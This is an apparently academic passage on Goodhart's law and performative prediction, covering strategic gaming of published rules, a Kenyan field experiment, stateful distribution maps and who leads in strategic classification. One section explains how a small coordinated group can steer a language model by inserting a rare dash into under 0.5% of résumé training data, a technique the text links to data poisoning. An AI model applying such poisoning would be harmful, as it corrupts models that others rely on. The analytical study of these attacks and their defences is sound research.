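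## Adversarial Goodhart: people who respond to a published rule

In world B, every pupil's score rose by the same amount, but real applicants choose how to respond to a rule, and some can game it much more easily than others. Performative prediction represents adversarial Goodhart mainly through strategic classification, where people who know the rule change their features to get a better decision.

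### From a person's choice to a distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues construct the map D(θ) from the original population, the published rule θ, and two functions that describe people's motives. One function gives the benefit of having certain features under the rule, and the other gives the cost of changing one's features. The data then arise in three steps:

1. Draw a person with features x and outcome y from the original population.
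2. Find the features x′ that maximize the benefit under θ minus the cost of moving from x to x′.
3. Output x′ together with the old outcome y.

Suppose that a university uses the noisy test and predicts an applicant's quality as θ times her score, measured from the average of her cohort. Each unit of predicted quality is worth 1 to her, and adding a points through test technique costs her a²/(2A), where A is her gaming ability. One more point always brings her θ, but its cost rises with the number she has already added, and the two are equal at

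a = Aθ.

With A = 4 and θ = ½, she adds two points, for a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. Adding one point or three would reduce her net gain from 0.5 to 0.375.

Because step 3 keeps the old outcome, every change in this recipe is gaming. To include improvement, step 3 would have to update y with a causal model. The distribution map allows this, and Perdomo and colleagues say their framework contains every kind of strategic adaptation they know of. Their theorems don't require a particular cost function, only a limit on how far the data move.

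Step 2 makes strong assumptions about people. They know the rule and their own costs, and they find the best response exactly.

### Committing first or refitting every year

The performatively optimal rule has the lowest loss after people have responded to it, so it is the best rule for a university to announce if the university foresees the response and will not change the rule afterwards. Game theorists call this outcome, in which one player commits first and the others react, a Stackelberg equilibrium.

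At a stable rule, neither the university nor the applicants can do better, given what the other is doing. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows that, in its model of gaming, a stable rule is exactly a Nash equilibrium if the university and the applicants choose at the same time. For distribution maps in general, it is only a resemblance, because the data may shift for reasons that don't involve anyone's choices.

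A university that refits its rule every year still publishes before the applicants respond. It gives up the advantage of moving first because it treats last year's gaming as a fact about applicants instead of a response to its rule. Under the conditions of the convergence theorem, and if the loss also changes at a limited rate, Perdomo and colleagues bound the resulting increase in loss by

2Lε(L_θ + Lε)/γ,

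where L_θ limits how fast the loss can change as the model changes.

Frankel and Kartik add that competition can produce the stable rule without any retraining. If many banks use the same credit data, a bank that deliberately underweights it loses out to its competitors, while applicants hardly notice the lower weight. A dominant search engine differs because websites adapt to its algorithm in particular.

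### Applicants who differ in gaming ability

Suppose half of the applicants have no access to coaching, so their A = 0, and the other half have A = 4. Gaming ability then has mean 2 and variance s² = 4. Assume it is independent of quality and of luck in the test. At θ = ½, coached applicants add two points to their scores, which raises the cohort average by one. Relative to that average, coached applicants are one point higher than before and the others are one point lower.

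The error in an applicant's predicted quality is

(1 − θ)G − θ · noise − θ²(A − average A).

The three terms are independent, so their variances add up to the expected squared error:

(1 − θ)² + θ² + s²θ⁴ = 1 − 2θ + 2θ² + s²θ⁴.

Without the last term, this is the loss from the original noisy test. The power of four arises because θ determines both how much people game and how much their gaming counts. For s² = 4, the results are:

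| Rule | Weight θ | Loss | Correlation between M and G | Weight that a refit would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.333 |
| Stable | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.62 | 0.385 |
| Optimal | 0.341 | 0.605 | 0.64 | 0.406 |

The untouched rule is the one that the university fitted before anyone gamed the test. Its loss on those data was 0.50, which the university expects to continue, but gaming raises it to 0.75. Retraining removes more than half of that increase. The weight starts at 0.50, moves to 0.333, 0.409, 0.375 and 0.390 with successive refits, and settles at 0.385. By coincidence, the first refit gives a loss of 0.605, almost exactly the lowest possible, and later refits move away from it. When gaming ability varies much more, the weight keeps swinging and never settles.

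When the university uses the optimal weight of 0.341, the weight that best fits its data is 0.406. If it switched to 0.406, applicants would game more and the data would get worse. Moving from the stable rule to the optimal one reduces gaming, which lowers the error of the best-fitting line by 0.020. But the optimal weight is not the best fit to the new data, which adds 0.010 back to the error.

The two rules differ little in squared error, but the choice between them also affects who gets in. Under both, most of the harm from gaming falls on uncoached applicants. If G and the noise are normal and the university admits the top 1% by score, about 99% of those admitted under the untouched rule are coached, compared with 94% under the optimal rule. The average quality of everyone admitted is 1.73 under the untouched rule and 1.76 under the optimal rule, compared with 1.88 without gaming.

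Coached applicants gain nothing overall, because each one's predicted quality rises by 2θ² relative to the cohort but the disutility of gaming is also 2θ². Uncoached applicants lose 2θ² in predicted quality. Yet no coached applicant would want to stop, because she would then fall behind the others.

Now suppose that everyone has A = 2. The cohort gains as many points on average as before, but everyone gains the same amount. Relative scores therefore don't change, and θ = ½ still has a loss of 0.50 if the university subtracts the cohort average. If it didn't, it would overrate everyone by half a unit and the loss would be 0.75, the same as for the unchanged rule in the mixed population. In the mixed population, the rule already subtracts the average, but no choice of θ brings the loss below 0.605 because differences in gaming ability make scores less informative about quality.

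The sensitivity ε is exactly 2 in both populations, because raw scores in each move by an average of two points per unit of θ. The framework can represent both kinds of gaming and calculate the loss from each, but its general theorems rely on ε, which does not distinguish a harmless shift from a damaging one. The university needs to know s² to make that distinction.

When everyone games a test equally well, the gaming is harmless only if scores can keep rising. Frankel and Kartik point out that a test with a maximum mark can still lose information, because the best applicants all end up at the top mark.

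### Giving manipulable data less weight

Frankel and Kartik's model has the same structure as the gaming model, but without noise in the test. Each person has a gaming ability and a natural level of the observed feature, which the decision-maker wants to know. The person raises the feature by their gaming ability times the rule's weight, and the decision-maker minimizes the squared error in estimating the natural level.

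In the main example, the two traits are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The naive weight is 1 because, before anyone games the rule, the feature shows exactly what the decision-maker wants to know. After people respond, the naive rule has an expected squared error of 1, no better than ignoring the feature and treating everyone as average. The stable weight is about 0.68, with an error of 0.32, and the optimal weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

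They proved that the optimal weight is always positive and below every positive stable weight. A stable rule already fits its own data as well as possible, so lowering its weight slightly barely worsens the fit. It also reduces gaming, which improves the data in direct proportion to the change. A small reduction therefore makes the rule better, and a longer argument shows that the best rule overall also has a lower weight than the stable ones. If the two traits are uncorrelated, the optimal weight is always more than 79% of the stable weight, however easy gaming becomes.

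A decision-maker may need to give manipulable data more weight than before people started gaming. This can happen when people with lower quality are better at gaming, because their gaming narrows the differences between scores and a higher weight can restore them. In an extreme case, a person whose quality is G above average has a gaming ability G/4 below average. At a weight of 2, the observed difference shrinks from G to G − 2 · G/4 = G/2, and multiplying by 2 gives back exactly G. The optimal weight is then twice the naive one. Frankel and Kartik consider a negative correlation between quality and gaming ability plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on quality.

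The conclusion also depends on what the decision-maker wants. The skill of preparing for a test may itself help students later, so suppose the university puts weight κ on gaming ability and 1 − κ on the natural level. In the example with uncorrelated traits, the advice reverses once κ exceeds 0.38, and the university should give scores more weight than the stable rule does. The advice may also reverse for an employer who benefits directly from the extra effort, but it becomes stronger for a government that counts the effort citizens waste on gaming as a loss. These results all assume rules that are linear in the data.

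Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, assume instead that everyone has the same costs of manipulation and that the statistician knows them. (Goodhart's law is named after this Goodhart.) The statistician fits a prediction rule to clean data and publishes the rule, which future applicants then game.

The paper connects gaming with two common ways of keeping regression coefficients small. Ridge regression limits the sum of their squares, and the lasso limits the sum of their absolute values. Suppose that changing any feature by an amount a costs an applicant ca²/2. She then changes a feature with coefficient β by β/c, which raises her prediction by β²/c. Across all features, her prediction rises by the sum of the squared coefficients divided by c. For example, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 and c = 2, every prediction is too high by ½. If ridge regression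 limits the sum of squares to t and the limit binds, every prediction is too high by t/c.

The lasso corresponds to a cost function that is almost zero for changes smaller than one unit and prohibitively high for larger ones. Everyone then moves every feature one unit in the favourable direction, which raises each prediction by the sum of the absolute coefficients, here 1.4. A tighter limit on the coefficients therefore reduces the error from gaming in both cases, even though statisticians introduced these limits to prevent overfitting.

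Ridge and lasso penalties are not necessarily the right answer to gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart showed that a statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can remove the error directly, by subtracting the expected increase from the intercept and leaving the other coefficients alone. They did not derive the best penalty from those costs. A penalty can even favour the wrong feature. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, one behaviour predicts the outcome better than another but is easier to fake. As the lasso penalty rises, the rule drops the harder-to-fake one first, because the penalty's effect depends only on how well each behaviour predicted the outcome before anyone gamed.

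If the cost depends on the percentage by which people change a feature, as Hennessy and Goodhart suggest for financial statements, the statistician has to correct the coefficients instead. With quadratic costs, the published coefficient b must satisfy

b + b²/c = the coefficient from the clean data.

If that coefficient is 0.75 and c = 1, the solution is b = 0.5. Firms then inflate the figure by 50%, and half of the inflated figure equals three quarters of the true one. Sometimes no solution exists, because firms hide more of an item the more heavily the rule penalizes it. With c = 1, the left-hand side is never below −0.25, so no published coefficient can reproduce a true coefficient of −0.5.

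In Hennessy and Goodhart's equilibrium, predictions are as accurate as if nobody had gamed the model, because everyone has the same manipulation costs. The remaining harm is the applicants' wasted effort. A stronger penalty would reduce this waste, so a statistician who cares only about accuracy chooses one that is too weak from society's point of view. Averaging two models also reduces the waste, and it halves manipulation costs if the models use entirely different features and would cause equal costs separately.

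### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. A logistic regression predicted default from ten features. Applicants could change three of them: the share of available credit they used, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk but faced a quadratic penalty for changing features, so the three features moved by −ε times their coefficients. These changes did not affect whether the applicant defaulted.

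Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only ε = 0.01 met the condition of their convergence theorem, so the theorem did not guarantee convergence for the other small values. With their settings, the theorem covers values of ε up to about 0.027 at most. Each feature had a standard deviation of 1, so at that limit an applicant would change a feature with a coefficient of 1 by less than 3% of a standard deviation.

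All applicants in this simulation have the same gaming ability, so a lender who knew ε could undo their changes exactly and recover the original data. The divergence at large ε is therefore caused by a failure of the retraining procedure, not lost information. The simulation shows when retraining can keep up with gaming, but it omits the damage caused by differences in gaming ability.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviours, all of which a random half of the population could game ten times as easily as the other half. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining then alternated between rules that gave the most manipulable behaviour a high weight and rules that gave it a low one. After a thousand rounds, the error in use still alternated between about 8,400 and 1,100, although each new rule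 had an error below 2 on the data used to fit it. A rule that took the response into account from the start had an error of 7.3 on the original data and 6.9 in use.

### The experiment in Kenya

Both simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond. Björkegren and colleagues measured people's responses in their Kenyan experiment. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, whose phones recorded more than 1,000 indicators of behaviour. Each week, the app offered every participant a randomly assigned "challenge" with its own payment rule.

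In some weeks the app paid a flat amount, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change that behaviour. The researchers used the responses to estimate the costs of manipulation and fitted rules that accounted for them. In the final stage, they tested these robust rules against standard lasso rules, and participants could earn up to about $10 a week. Some participants saw the formula and an earnings calculator, while others were told only what the formula was meant to predict, such as whether they had a high income.

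This experiment comes closer than the simulations to measuring a distribution map, because the researchers set the rule at random and observed the resulting behaviour. It also supports the main assumption of the gaming model. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills found it only 9% easier, so most of the variation came from traits the researchers had not recorded. An institution with the same data could not simply correct each person's score for gaming ability. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people, so the most manipulable features lose the most information.

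The rules for income show what anticipating manipulation changes:

| Behaviour | Standard rule (US cents per action) | Robust rule (US cents per action) |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing call | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on sent texts, which people can change very easily, by almost three quarters, but it cuts the weight on calls by only 13%. This applies Frankel and Kartik's advice to each feature separately.

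Across all targets, the researchers' model predicted that the robust rules would do slightly worse than the standard ones without gaming, with a typical error in the payments of $3.74 against $3.66. With gaming and full disclosure, it predicted errors of $4.02 for the robust rules and $7.78 for the standard ones. When measured, disclosure reduced the performance of the robust rules by 9.3% and that of the standard rules by 23%. The robust rules' loss was therefore 59% smaller, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. It is fairly clear that the robust rules lost less, but how much less is uncertain.

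People also need to know the rule to game it well. When they hadn't seen the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction the rule rewarded. When they had seen it, 75% went in the rewarded direction, although few individual estimates were statistically significant. Step 2 of the strategic-classification recipe is therefore a more accurate description of people who have seen the formula than of people who have to guess it.

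Secrecy may not last, though. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender for several months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day.

Several features of the design limit how far the results generalize. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in whether people scored above the median on an intelligence test, so even the original rules were weak. Björkegren and colleagues say in their appendix that they preferred targets for which the standard and robust rules were sufficiently different. They note that this tends to select rules unusually sensitive to manipulation, so the 23% may overstate the loss for a typical rule. Each challenge also lasted only a week, so participants had little time to find better ways to game the rules.

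Experiments of this kind are expensive, so the appendix examines whether survey questions about hypothetical rewards could replace them. For income, the researchers' model predicts that a rule based on the survey answers would reduce error about 80% as much as a rule based on the experimental estimates. For intelligence, it predicts no benefit from the survey-based rule.

### Which adversarial cases the recipe covers

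Strategic classification most closely matches the normal cobra effect, one of the three adversarial cases that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. In the gaming model, test technique is the overlooked cause through which the agent raises M. The framework represents this effect, and an institution that knows s² can also calculate its size.

In the cobra story, the bounty made the problem worse by leaving more snakes than before, which the standard recipe can't represent. Step 3 keeps every outcome as it was, so gaming can make quality harder to predict but can't lower it. A distribution map can include the extra snakes, but only if someone counts live snakes as well as dead ones.

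The non-causal cobra effect, where the agent only selects harder on M, would occur if applicants took the noisy test several times and submitted their best score. If half of them submit the best of ten attempts and the other half take the test once, the lowest possible loss for a linear rule rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If everyone submits the best of ten, it falls to 0.26, because luck varies less from person to person in the best of ten attempts than in a single attempt. Here too, the harm comes from differences between applicants. The recipe can handle this case with a small change to step 2, so that the applicant chooses how many times to take the test and her score depends partly on luck.

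The case named after Campbell's law fits less well. Suppose an employer hires on a test score that reflects both ability and polish, and a recruitment agency earns a larger commission on some candidates. Once the agency knows about the test, it sends mainly polished candidates with high commissions. The employer then hires the highest scorers among them, which serves the agency's goal. No candidate has changed a feature, and the agency isn't an applicant seeking a better decision for itself. A distribution map can still describe the candidates who arrive under each rule. But the employer doesn't record commissions, so its data may look the same as if the candidates had paid for coaching. The two situations call for different remedies, such as recruiting directly in the first and changing the test in the second.

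*(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a post, quotes Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial definitions and calls them incomplete and too focused on an agent facing a regulator. The same objection applies to strategic classification, where each applicant responds only to the current rule, without looking ahead to the next one or coordinating with anyone else.

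## Agents who remember, anticipate or act together

Perdomo and colleagues require a model to induce the same data whenever an institution deploys it. This implies three things about the people who produce the data:

- They do not learn new methods between deployments. If they did, the same rule would give different data next year.
- They do not plan for the next retraining. If they did, the data would depend on when they expected it, as well as on θ.
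- They do not choose their behaviour in order to change θ. They take the rule as given and respond to it.

All three can fail in ordinary cases, and the framework then misses part of adversarial Goodhart.

### Populations with a memory

Suppose coaching schools in the gaming model find better techniques and double the coached applicants' gaming ability A from 4 to 8. The loss at the old stable weight of 0.385 then rises from 0.615 to 0.88. Retraining lowers it to 0.705, but if A rises above about 11, retraining no longer converges.

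Here the framework misses the discovery of an overlooked cause of M, which is the first step in Manheim and Garrabrant's normal cobra effect. A single distribution map can describe the applicants before the discovery or after it, but not both.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add memory by letting the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model:

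D_t = Tr(D_{t−1}; θ_t).

They call Tr a transition map and the framework "stateful". The framework can describe a population where a fixed share of people adapt to the new rule each round while the rest behave as before.

Their sensitivity condition limits both influences with one number. If two populations start a distance w apart and face models a distance v apart, their next data are at most ε(w + v) apart. When ε is below 1 and the institution keeps the same model, the data settle at one long-run distribution, whatever they looked like at first. Retraining converges to a model that has the lowest loss on its own long-run data if

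ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

This is stricter than the original condition, ε < γ/β. An example from Brown and colleagues shows why. Suppose that each new outcome equals ε times the sum of the last outcome and the forecast, plus 1, and that the institution minimizes squared error, so β and γ are both 2. Refitting sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so each outcome is 2ε times the previous one, plus 1. With ε = 0.6, the original condition holds, and the forecasts would settle at 2.5 if outcomes didn't depend on the last outcome. With that dependence, they go from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. With ε = 0.4, they settle at 5.

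The new condition is equivalent to the old one applied to the data's long-run sensitivity to the model. A change in the model first moves the data by at most ε per unit, and memory then adds at most ε², ε³ and so on, for a total of at most ε/(1 − ε). This total is below γ/β exactly when ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. The closeness theorem carries over in the same way, so a stable model is at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) away from the model with the lowest long-run loss.

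The theorem still excludes many harmless cases. Under Brown and colleagues' definition of smoothness, β is never smaller than γ, so ε must be below ½. This means that more than half of any difference between two populations must disappear each round. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a case where only one applicant in ten adapts each year, because 90% of the difference remains.

Slow adaptation is less of a problem than this suggests, because such a population also responds slowly to a new rule. If m limits the effect of the old data and r limits the effect of the model, the long-run sensitivity is r/(1 − m). When one applicant in ten adapts each year, r and 1 − m are both a tenth of what they would be if everyone adapted at once, so the long-run sensitivity is unchanged. Brown and colleagues proved a similar result for groups that respond to rules from earlier rounds. Retraining converges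 under the original condition, ε < γ/β, however many such groups there are.

Groups that respond slowly can still receive fewer favourable predictions while they catch up. Brown and colleagues simulated three identical groups of loan applicants. One group responded to the lender's current rule, and the other two responded one and two rounds late. Over the first ten rounds, at one strength of response, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. When the lender waited for every group to catch up before retraining, the difference was 2.09%.

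A discovery that people never forget is a harder case. Suppose two universities use the same rule, but only one has applicants who have found a new way to game it. If ε is below 1, the two sets of data must become identical over time, so the trick must either die out or spread to the other university. If coaching schools keep every old technique and continue to add new ones, m is 1 and the long-run sensitivity is infinite.

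### Who moves first

Drivers for ride-sharing platforms have sometimes logged off together, waited for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and then logged back on. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, use this observation by Möhlmann and Zalmanson to question the usual assumption that the institution first commits to a rule and people then respond. The drivers act first, knowing how the pricing algorithm will react, rather than responding to the current fare.

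Manheim and Garrabrant use the term adversarial misalignment for cases where an agent acts knowing how the regulator will later use the measure. An agent who best responds to the current rule does not take that later use into account.

In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, a classifier's designer and the people it classifies adapt at different speeds, and the slower side leads because the faster side has time to adapt fully between the slower side's moves. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it, so the designer should choose the filter with their eventual response in mind. If the designer retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, each week's emails will mostly meet filters that have already adapted to them, so the spammers should choose emails that lead to a filter favourable to them.

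Zrnic and colleagues proved this for people who learn well enough that their average results eventually match those of the best single action. An institution that can update faster than its users can therefore choose whether to lead or follow. Surprisingly, it may do better by letting the users lead.

A simplified version of their regression example shows how. The outcome is y = x + noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Everyone wants a high prediction and can freely add up to 3 points to x. The university predicts θx, without a constant term.

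| Who leads | Points added | θ | Rise in each prediction | Squared error beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the university leads, every applicant adds the full 3 points whenever θ is positive, so the university can hardly trust x. If the applicants lead, they know that adding more points will make the university lower θ, so they do best by adding only 1, and both sides are better off.

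In the distribution map, by contrast, people respond only to the current rule. They add 3 points under every positive θ, so ε is 0 for these rules, and θ = 0.1 is both stable and performatively optimal. This optimality assumes that applicants do not anticipate retraining. The university's error would be lower if they did.

The example also depends on the model having no constant term. With one, the university could subtract the points that everyone adds, and its extra error would be zero whoever led. Zrnic and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, too, neither side does worse when the agents lead. In that case, only people with the unfavourable outcome manipulate their features, so a constant could not simply undo the change. In their simulations, both sides clearly preferred the agents to lead in some settings, such as when people could move their features by 2 and at most half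 of the people had the favourable outcome. When people could move their features by only 1, the long-run result was the same whoever led.

Another problem with treating applicants as leaders is that they can lead only if they act together. Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population's behaviour as one choice, but a single applicant has almost no effect on θ. If everyone else adds 1 point and θ is 0.5, one applicant can add 3 points and raise her prediction by 1.5 instead of 0.5. If everyone reasons this way, θ falls back to 0.1.

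### How a small group can steer a classifier

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that coordinate their data to influence what a firm's model learns. In its model, a fraction α of the population joins the group and the rest behave as usual. The group wants the classifier to assign a chosen label to anyone who displays a certain signal, such as an unusual formatting mark in a résumé. Its members add the signal to their data and, if they can, change their recorded labels to the chosen one.

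Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that would carry the signal anyway. If the firm picks the most accurate classifier for the data it sees, the signal works for at least a fraction

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

of people who use it. The group supplies a fraction α of the data, all with the signal and the chosen label, while everyone else supplies at most (1 − α)ξ with the signal. The most accurate classifier goes with the more common label, so the group wins wherever it outnumbers the others. If one ordinary résumé in a thousand has the mark, a group of 1% is guaranteed a success rate of 90%, and a group of 0.5% is guaranteed 80%. At 0.1%, the guarantee disappears.

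Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. In more than 2,000 runs, they trained a small language model on 25,000 of the résumés to predict up to ten IT skills from a résumé. The group's signal was a rare kind of dash, inserted every 20 words. When the group could change both text and labels, it consistently controlled the prediction with fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data.

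Changing labels is often impossible, so another strategy adds the dash only to résumés that already have the target skill. This strategy needed about 10% of the résumés with that skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset for the three skills tested. The model then included the skill among its predictions, but did not consistently rank it first. Longer training made both strategies more effective, so a firm that fits its data better may be easier to steer.

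The experiment assumes the firm does nothing about the signal. A firm that removed unusual characters before training would defeat this strategy, and the group would need a signal harder to separate from ordinary writing.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, so it does not capture this influence, which depends on how strongly the model responds to the data. If the group adds the same dash whatever the current model is, the data do not depend on θ and ε is 0. One round of retraining then gives a model that is both stable and optimal, even though the group has chosen part of what that model does.

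For smooth, strongly convex losses, the proof of the convergence theorem also shows that that influence is at most βw/γ when the data move by a distance w. If 0.5% of people each move their data by a distance of 10, then w is 0.05. This bound does not apply to the language model in the experiment, because its loss is not convex.

Even with convex losses, a small group can impose a model that is almost as good as the best one for ordinary people. At the target model, the average loss on ordinary data still has a nonzero slope, which the group's data must cancel. If that slope is 0.1 and the group can supply data with a slope of 9.9 in the opposite direction, a group of 1% is enough, since 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.01 × 9.9.

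Whether people join depends on what the prediction is worth to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suppose that a platform promotes the products its model selects and that promotion increases revenue by an amount b. On average, members of the group then gain at least S(α) · b. But outsiders may benefit too. In a calculation by Hardt and colleagues, if joining costs 0.2 and outsiders receive 60% of the benefit S, joining is worthwhile only when S is above 0.5. If the group uses a mark that one résumé in a thousand already has, a group of about 0.2% can guarantee that S is high enough. Below the threshold, the group may need outside money to get started. If outsiders can copy the mark and receive the full benefit, joining is never worthwhile.

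Later research has studied more realistic groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, includes work on music listeners who edit their playlists to promote lesser-known artists. It finds that changing one playlist has little effect, but many coordinated changes can increase an artist's exposure while largely preserving the recommendations other users receive. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers firms that train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model.

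When several groups act at once, the result depends on their sizes and on how well their aims match, according to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025). For example, if two groups use the same dash to promote different labels, the most accurate classifier predicts the larger group's label and the smaller group gains nothing.

### Corrupting the records

A group that changes labels goes beyond ordinary gaming because it alters the record by which the firm judges its model. Hardt and colleagues regard their groups as people pursuing legitimate interests, but the technique is closely related to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training data to make a model fail. Donald Campbell's warning about "corruption pressures" covers such tampering. Manheim and Garrabrant's teacher who changes grades is another example, if the teacher is treated as an agent with their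 own goals rather than as the regulator.

In the noisy test, suppose teachers are meant to assess each pupil's quality G but copy the test score M into the record for a share q of pupils. The university fits its rule θM to these records.

| Share of records copied | Fitted θ | Error on the records | Error in predicting G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
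| All | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The model appears to improve as the records get worse. When teachers copy every score, the rule fits the records perfectly but predicts G no better than treating everyone as average. If the copying does not depend on θ, ε is 0 and the fitted rule is stable and optimal.

Corrupting the records is more serious than gaming a feature. When applicants inflate their scores, the university can eventually see from honest records of G that the scores have become less informative. Corrupted records remove that check, and retraining fits the model to the corruption. The university could ask examiners independent of the teachers to assess 100 randomly chosen pupils. If half of the records were copies, the average squared error for these pupils would be about 0.625 instead of the reported 0.375. With normal distributions, the standard error would be about 0.09, so the difference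 would usually be noticeable.

### Adding more to the state

One possible remedy is to include everything that matters in the state, such as the techniques people know, the groups they belong to and the true outcomes. Institutions could then use reinforcement learning, a general method for choosing actions when each action affects later situations and rewards. Perdomo and colleagues accept that any performative prediction problem can be written this way, but say that doing so loses much of the structure that makes the problem tractable. They also observe that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction if D(θ) describes the situations and actions that result from following policy θ. Since each framework can contain the other, we learn little about how to solve a problem from the fact that it can be written in one of them.

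Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that in a stateful map, the current distribution is the state and the choice of model is the action. The institution can still use the data from each deployment to judge other models, as in the bandit method of Jagadeesan and colleagues. A general reinforcement-learning method that used only the reward would ignore this information. If the effect of the population's past also fades quickly enough, plain retraining works, and the institution never has to deploy a model just to observe its effects.

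This advantage depends on the data containing everything relevant about the past. Suppose two universities have identical data and use the same rule, but a coaching school near one of them has developed a course that it will start selling next year. Their data will differ next year, so no transition map based on this year's data and rule can describe both. Adding the course to the state would solve the problem in theory, but neither university can observe the course.

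Anticipation is a problem even if the institution observes everything. Suppose a platform switches from yearly to weekly retraining without changing its current model. Its users may immediately behave differently because they expect it to react faster. The next data now depend on the platform's future behavior, which a transition map based on the current data and model leaves out. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not describe this either, because it assumes one learner in an environment that follows fixed rules, whereas this is a game in which both sides plan ahead.

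Recent theory has moved towards more general forms of memory. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses the stateful map as its general setting, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on every model deployed so far. Brown and colleagues recommend that institutions relying on the simpler transition map treat the guarantees as conditional, because there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed map exists or how sensitive it is.

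## How an agent's capability raises the sensitivity of the data

A distribution map's sensitivity ε depends on what the people behind the data can do, even if the map stays the same over time. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, changing a feature by a distance a subtracts a²/(2ε) from an applicant's utility, so a tool that halves this loss doubles ε. Agents' ability to find their best response more precisely can also raise ε.

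More capable agents can cause three different problems:

- The data respond strongly but smoothly to θ, so ε is large but finite.
- The data jump when θ crosses some value, so no finite ε exists.
- The data under a single model have a spike or a gap, typically at a cutoff.

Spikes and jumps can each occur without the other. A spike appears in the data from one model, while a jump is a large difference between the data that two nearly identical models induce.

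### A strong but smooth response

In the gaming model, an applicant with gaming ability A adds Aθ points to her test score, and A has variance s² across applicants. Without gaming, scores have a variance of 2. Gaming adds s²θ² to that but leaves the covariance between score and quality at 1. When the university refits its rule, it therefore gets

θ_next = 1/(2 + s²θ²).

A high weight this year causes more gaming, which leads to a low weight next year. Whether these swings die out depends on the slope of the formula. If this year's weight is above the stable weight θ by a small amount d, next year's is below it by about 2s²θ³ · d. Since s²θ³ = 1 − 2θ, the size of the error is multiplied by about 2(1 − 2θ) each year.

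For s² = 4, the stable weight is 0.385 and this factor is 0.46, so each correction shrinks the error by more than half. The stable weight falls as s² rises, reaching ¼ at s² = 32, where the factor is 1. Above 32, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and the weight ends up alternating between two values whose sum is ½ and whose product is 2/s².

As before, half of the applicants have no gaming ability in this table, and the other half have the ability shown:

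| Ability of coached applicants | s² | Weight that retraining leads to | Expected squared error in use | Error at the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.385 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 36 | 0.17 and 0.33 in turn | 0.75 and 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.04 and 0.46 in turn | 0.92 and 4.83 | 0.82 |

At s² = 100, the university nearly ignores the test one year and trusts it almost fully the next. When the weight is 0.04, hardly anyone games the test, so the scores look reliable and the refit raises the weight to 0.46. That rule has an error of 0.54 on the data used to fit it, but 4.83 in use. The average error over both years is about 2.9, nearly three times the error from ignoring the test and treating everyone as average.

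Convergence is quick when the coached applicants' ability is 4, and the threshold is at 11.3, less than three times as high. We can't find this threshold from the sensitivity ε, because ε depends on the average gaming ability and not on how much that ability varies.

The convergence theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the loss to be curved in θ at every data point. For an applicant with an exactly average score, the prediction is the same whatever the weight, so her squared error has no curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* lists squared loss among the common losses that fail this condition.

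The university can stop the cycling by updating more slowly. If it moves the weight halfway to the new best fit each year, at s² = 100 the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.19 and 0.18, and settles at the stable value of 0.185. Near the stable weight, half steps shrink any error by at least half, however large s² is.

Updating the model in smaller steps doesn't generally give a better convergence guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues also studied repeated gradient descent, in which the institution adjusts the model slightly each round instead of refitting it completely. Their condition for convergence is stricter than the one for full retraining, and in their credit simulation this method also diverged when ε was large. They left open whether the gap between the two conditions is real or only results from their proof.

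A stable weight still exists for the university, even if a strong but smooth response stops retraining from reaching it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters come from a closed, bounded and convex set.

### Agents that switch all at once

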